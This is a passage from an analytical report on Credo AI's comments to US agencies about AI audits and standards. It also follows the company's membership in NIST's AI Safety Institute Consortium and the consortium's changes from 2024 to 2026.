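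Alan Davidson headed NTIA during the inquiry, and the Center for American Progress (2023) addressed its comment to him. Someone of the same name signed Credo AI's 2021 letter to NIST as an adviser, but the name alone does not establish that they are the same person. Even if they are, that would not be evidence that Credo AI influenced the report, whose recommendations many other commenters also supported.

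### Whether to make audits mandatory

Commenters disagreed about whether the government should require independent audits. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2023), the country's largest business lobby, favoured risk-based rules that would fill gaps in existing law. Goodman lists it among the commenters who thought voluntary commitments were enough, and among those who considered internal assessments more mature than external audits. The Chamber's technology arm estimated that an audit would cost "hundreds of thousands of dollars".

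That cost matters much more to small companies. A $300,000 audit would add 0.3% to a development budget of $100 million but 30% to a budget of $1 million. The Certification Working Group, another commenter, replied that audits were cheap compared with the overall cost of development and the effects of the technology. This is plausible for a large foundation model but less so for a start-up's first product. The report recognised the problem and recommended mandatory audits only for high-risk systems.

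On the other side, the AFL-CIO, the main American federation of trade unions, wanted mandatory audits because it did not trust companies to regulate themselves. The accounting firm PwC proposed a middle course in which companies would have to either disclose an independent assessment or say that they had not had one. PwC sells assurance services, so, like Credo AI, it had a commercial interest in its proposal.

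Consumer Reports, a nonprofit that tests products, stressed that the type of audit researchers can do depends on the information they can get. Credo AI had made much the same point to New York City when it asked for auditors to have both the model and the demographic data. A legally required audit achieves little if the auditor sees only what the company chooses to provide.

Goodman's notes cite some commenters as favouring mandatory audits and others as favouring voluntary ones, but Credo AI is in neither group. Like the Chamber, it worried that standards were immature, but it wanted to develop them, with companies trying out requirements in the proposed sandbox. In 2021 it had also suggested to NIST that third-party governance organisations could test which policies work.

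### Standards for auditing AI

In June 2024 Credo AI asked NIST to include in its plan for international standards work a standard for auditing how organisations manage AI risk. Gamboa said standard guidelines would make audits consistent and reproducible, so that two auditors examining the same company would follow similar steps. The company also wanted clearer definitions of terms such as "algorithmic discrimination" and "AI impact assessment", and suggested that NIST explore mutual recognition agreements, under which one country accepts checks done under another country's rules.

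International bodies were already working on much of this. In December 2023 ISO and its sister organisation, the IEC, had published ISO/IEC 42001, which sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI systems. Auditors can use it as their criteria. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets requirements for the bodies that conduct these audits and issue certificates. ISO/IEC 42005, also published in 2025, gives guidance on assessing an AI system's impact on people and society.

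Together these standards provide most of what Credo AI asked for in 2024, but not what it wanted from New York City in 2022. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is evidence that a company has suitable procedures for managing AI, not that a particular tool treats applicants fairly. A certified vendor could still sell a tool with an impact ratio of 0.75.

Credo AI also wanted standards that organisations of any size could use. Cost is one obstacle. Goodman calculated that the international standards mentioned in the comments to NTIA would cost more than $1,700 to buy, and a small company would probably find it harder to pay for the staff time needed to apply them.

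Standards bodies are also poorly suited to decide how much inequality is acceptable. The Center for Democracy & Technology told NTIA that a standard for bias audits might have to specify how far results may differ by race or sex before a system counts as biased. The report concluded that such decisions require laws or regulations. New York City had the power to set such a limit for hiring tools, but its rules require employers to publish the ratio between groups' results and set no minimum for it.

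## Membership of the US AI Safety Institute Consortium

In February 2024 Credo AI joined the US AI Safety Institute Consortium (AISIC), a group of outside organisations that NIST convened to help it work out how to measure and test AI. The company was still a member in October 2026. Its contribution is hard to assess because NIST has published very little about the consortium's work.

### How NIST set up the consortium

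On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that gave NIST several tasks on AI. These included producing the generative AI companion to the AI RMF, guidance on identifying AI-generated content, benchmarks for evaluating and auditing AI capabilities, and environments for testing AI systems (NIST, 2023). Two days later the administration announced a US AI Safety Institute within NIST. On 2 November NIST invited organisations to join a consortium that would support the institute's work.

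Each applicant had to send a letter of interest explaining the role it wanted, its expertise, and the products, data or other resources it would bring. *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023), NIST's formal notice of the call for members, listed 17 areas of expertise, from AI governance and data documentation to psychometrics. Members could also contribute models, computing infrastructure or space for workshops.

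NIST said it would choose among complete letters on a first-come, first-served basis. It had received more than 600 letters by 15 January 2024, according to NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium FAQs* (2023), or about three for every member at the launch. Many applicants were therefore not in the first group, but because the process favored early applicants over better ones, selection is weak evidence of the quality of a company's work.

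Most members signed a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), a contract under which a federal laboratory does joint research with outside organisations. The laboratory may contribute staff, equipment and facilities, but the law does not allow it to pay its partners. NIST could make other arrangements for organisations that could not legally sign one.

Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo launched the consortium on 8 February 2024 with more than 200 members. Its first tasks, according to NIST (2024), included writing guidelines for managing risk, evaluating the capabilities of AI systems, watermarking AI-generated content and red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses). The members included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, as well as hospitals, banks, the New York Public Library and Beck's Superior Hybrids, a seed company.

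Members could work in smaller groups on particular subjects, such as chemical and biological security. There is no public roster of who took part in which group.

### What membership gave a company

Members could join shared research projects, exchange information with NIST staff and each other, and help evaluate prototypes of new tests. This work gave them a chance to influence NIST's methods before the agency published a draft for comment. Early knowledge could also be commercially useful to a company like Credo AI, which turns NIST's guidance into checklists. If a group were designing a template for red-teaming results, for instance, a member could start planning how to add the template to its software.

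Membership brought no regulatory power. A member could propose a test, but NIST would decide whether to publish it, and companies could still decline to use it.

Membership did not mean that NIST had approved a company's products. NIST warned applicants in 2023 that it could not guarantee it would use the products they offered, and it now requires members to state that NIST does not evaluate or endorse commercial products through the consortium. Credo AI's membership therefore shows that it agreed to do research with NIST but is not evidence that its software works.

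### Credo AI's announcement

Credo AI announced its membership on the day the consortium launched. Fuelle and colleagues called the company a "full participant" and described the consortium as a continuation of its "longstanding partnership with NIST". "Full participant" may mean only that its membership was not provisional. In its list of the first members, NIST (2024) marked five organisations as provisional, including Stability AI and Thomson Reuters. Credo AI and nearly all the other members had no such label.

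Nextgov's *Commerce announces AI safety consortium* included Credo AI among the "notable members", followed by CrowdStrike and the Cyber Risk Institute. The same two names follow Credo AI in NIST's alphabetical list, so the mention isn't strong evidence of special standing.

To support its claim of a partnership, Credo AI said it had contributed to the development of the AI RMF and attended the framework's launch at the Commerce Department. It had sent comments to NIST, as did many others. The company also said many of its customers struggled to identify risks and lacked technical expertise, especially with generative AI. It hoped the consortium would help, and again argued for disclosure by suppliers.

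Much of the post was an advertisement. Directly after announcing the membership, Fuelle and colleagues described Credo AI's Policy Pack for the AI RMF, promised that it would reduce customers' exposure to risk, and invited readers to contact the company. They did not claim that NIST had approved the product, but a buyer unfamiliar with how the consortium worked could easily have read the membership as a recommendation.

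In the post, Credo AI said it would contribute expertise in AI governance and risk management, but it did not name a working group, project or document it would help produce.

### Whether Credo AI contributed anything

Credo AI has no publicly known working-group role, deliverable or credit in a NIST publication from its work in the consortium. Its comments to NIST in February and June 2024 are not evidence of consortium work, because any organisation could respond to those requests. In April 2024 Credo AI publicised a panel with Reva Schwartz of NIST on putting the AI RMF into practice. The panel shows that the company was in contact with NIST, but it was not consortium work.

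Outsiders know little about what any member did, so Credo AI may still have contributed. NIST promised in 2023 that the consortium's work would be "open and transparent". Yet FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reported in May 2026 that the agency had not shared records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments. NIST has since dropped the promise from its application page, where it now says it will give members the complete list of activities.

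The same problem affects claims by Credo AI's competitors. BABL AI, which audits AI systems, announced its membership on the same day as Credo AI. *BABL AI Lauds Launch of US AI Safety Institute Consortium* (Werner, 2024) quotes the firm's chief executive, Shea Brown, as saying that the institute's plan to develop a science of measurement matched the firm's mission. Holistic AI, which sells governance software, called itself an "inaugural member" and said it looked forward to joining working groups. NIST's February 2024 list does not include Holistic AI, so the firm may have joined shortly afterwards.

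The first members also included Trustible, another governance software company; the audit firm O'Neil Risk Consulting & Algorithmic Auditing; and all of the Big Four accounting firms, so membership did little to set Credo AI apart in its market. It may have been more useful for avoiding the appearance of being left out of a group that its rivals had joined.

### The change of direction in 2025

The consortium lost its original mandate on 20 January 2025, when President Trump revoked Biden's executive order (Crowell, *Trump Administration Seeks Input from Public on National Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*, 2025). NIST kept the consortium but changed what it wanted from members.

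In March, WIRED reported on a new version of the members' agreement. According to EMEA Tribune's repost of the report, *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove ‘Ideological Bias’*, NIST had removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of members. NIST had also dropped work on labelling synthetic content and tracing where content came from, and instead asked members to prioritise "reducing ideological bias".

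The reported wording does not define that bias, so the instruction is hard to turn into a test. One evaluator might check whether a chatbot answers questions from the left and the right equally fully, while another might object to any adjustment meant to make results fairer between racial groups. Whitford (2025) wrote in *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics* that the directive raised questions about how political priorities could shape NIST's evaluations. The loss of fairness was a particular setback for Credo AI because it had asked New York City for more thorough tests of bias in hiring tools.

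The institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, announced in February that she would leave, according to NBC News' *Trump administration cuts 'Safety' from AI Safety Institute*. In June the Commerce Department turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI still evaluates the most advanced models, but in a March 2026 presentation, NIST (2026) described CAISI's focus as promoting the adoption of American AI at home and abroad, securing it, protecting it from adversaries and tracking competition with China.

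### The consortium in 2026

On 29 May 2026 NIST renamed the group the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium and invited new members. The agency now based the work on a 2020 law, a Trump executive order and the AI Action Plan of July 2025, according to its notice (NIST, 2026). The plan had recommended using the consortium to develop ways of measuring AI. NIST expected activities to "resume in earnest" that August, which suggests that little had been happening.

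NIST announced six task groups:

- **Testing:** drafting standards for deciding whether an AI system meets its design requirements and suits its intended use.
- **Risk annotation:** developing tools to assess the risks and effects of AI.
- **Evaluation methods:** identifying the main gaps in the science of evaluating AI.
- **Limits of language models:** working with IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, on problems such as misinformation and leaks of sensitive information.
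- **Documentation cards:** writing templates for documenting datasets, models, whole AI systems and the tests carried out on them.
- **Chemical and biological security:** continuing the earlier group's work on evaluating AI that could be relevant to such threats.

The documentation group most closely matches what Credo AI has wanted since 2021. Its remit includes whole systems, which NIST left out of the draft templates it published in July 2026. A common template could give the company a standard format to build into its software. It is not publicly known whether Credo AI belongs to the group.

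Some of Credo AI's interests are still on NIST's list of desired expertise after the change of administration. On its application page, updated in October 2026, NIST replaced "AI" with "super intelligence" but kept most of the subjects from 2023.

| Change since 2023 | Areas of expertise |
|---|---|
| Kept | Data and documentation, measurement, governance, design and development, deployment, testing, explainability, workforce skills, psychometrics, economic analysis |
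| Dropped | Safety, trustworthy AI, responsible AI, fairness, red-teaming, human–AI teaming, socio-technical methods |
| Added | Security vulnerabilities |

Credo AI can still offer its knowledge of governance and documentation. Members can study fairness even though it was dropped from the list, and the task group on language models still has "bias effects" in its name. But a company that wanted to work on fairness could no longer cite it as one of NIST's stated priorities.

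Credo AI appears on the membership list that NIST updated on 20 October 2026, as do Holistic AI and Trustible. The company has presumably signed the amended agreement, because NIST told existing members they had to. BABL AI is not on the list, although in a February 2026 update it had described its participation as continuing. NIST gives no reason for the absence.

The consortium now appears to be smaller. NIST said in May that the consortium had brought together more than 280 organisations, but the October list has about 190 entries, and a few institutions appear twice. Some organisations may have left, and others may not have completed the new paperwork. Original members no longer listed include the AFL-CIO Technology Institute, Data & Society and the Electronic Privacy Information Center. The Center for Democracy & Technology and the National Fair Housing Alliance are still listed, and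 the defence companies Boeing, Lockheed Martin and RTX have joined since the launch.

Members now have much less freedom to publicize their membership. Under the amended agreement, they may publish only a fixed statement that describes the collaboration and says NIST does not endorse any product, according to NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*. They may share NIST's own announcements, but NIST asks to review opinion articles and other outside pieces before publication. Credo AI's 2024 post would not meet these terms because it combined news of the membership with a sales pitch and did not include a disclaimer of NIST endorsement. This does not mean the post broke the rules in force at the time.

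### Credo AI's later filings

Credo AI has no known filing in response to the 2025 request on the AI Action Plan or CAISI's 2026 request on securing AI agents. The selection of comments on agents in *Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Oh Lam, 2026) includes none from the company.

Credo AI has described its recommendations for the Action Plan only in outline. In August 2025, Singh and Ray listed the topics as standards, AI evaluation, open-source innovation, supply-chain governance and the government's own use of AI. The company's earlier submissions also covered standards and the supply chain, but it is unclear from the list whether Credo AI still wanted mandatory disclosure or a federal AI regulator.
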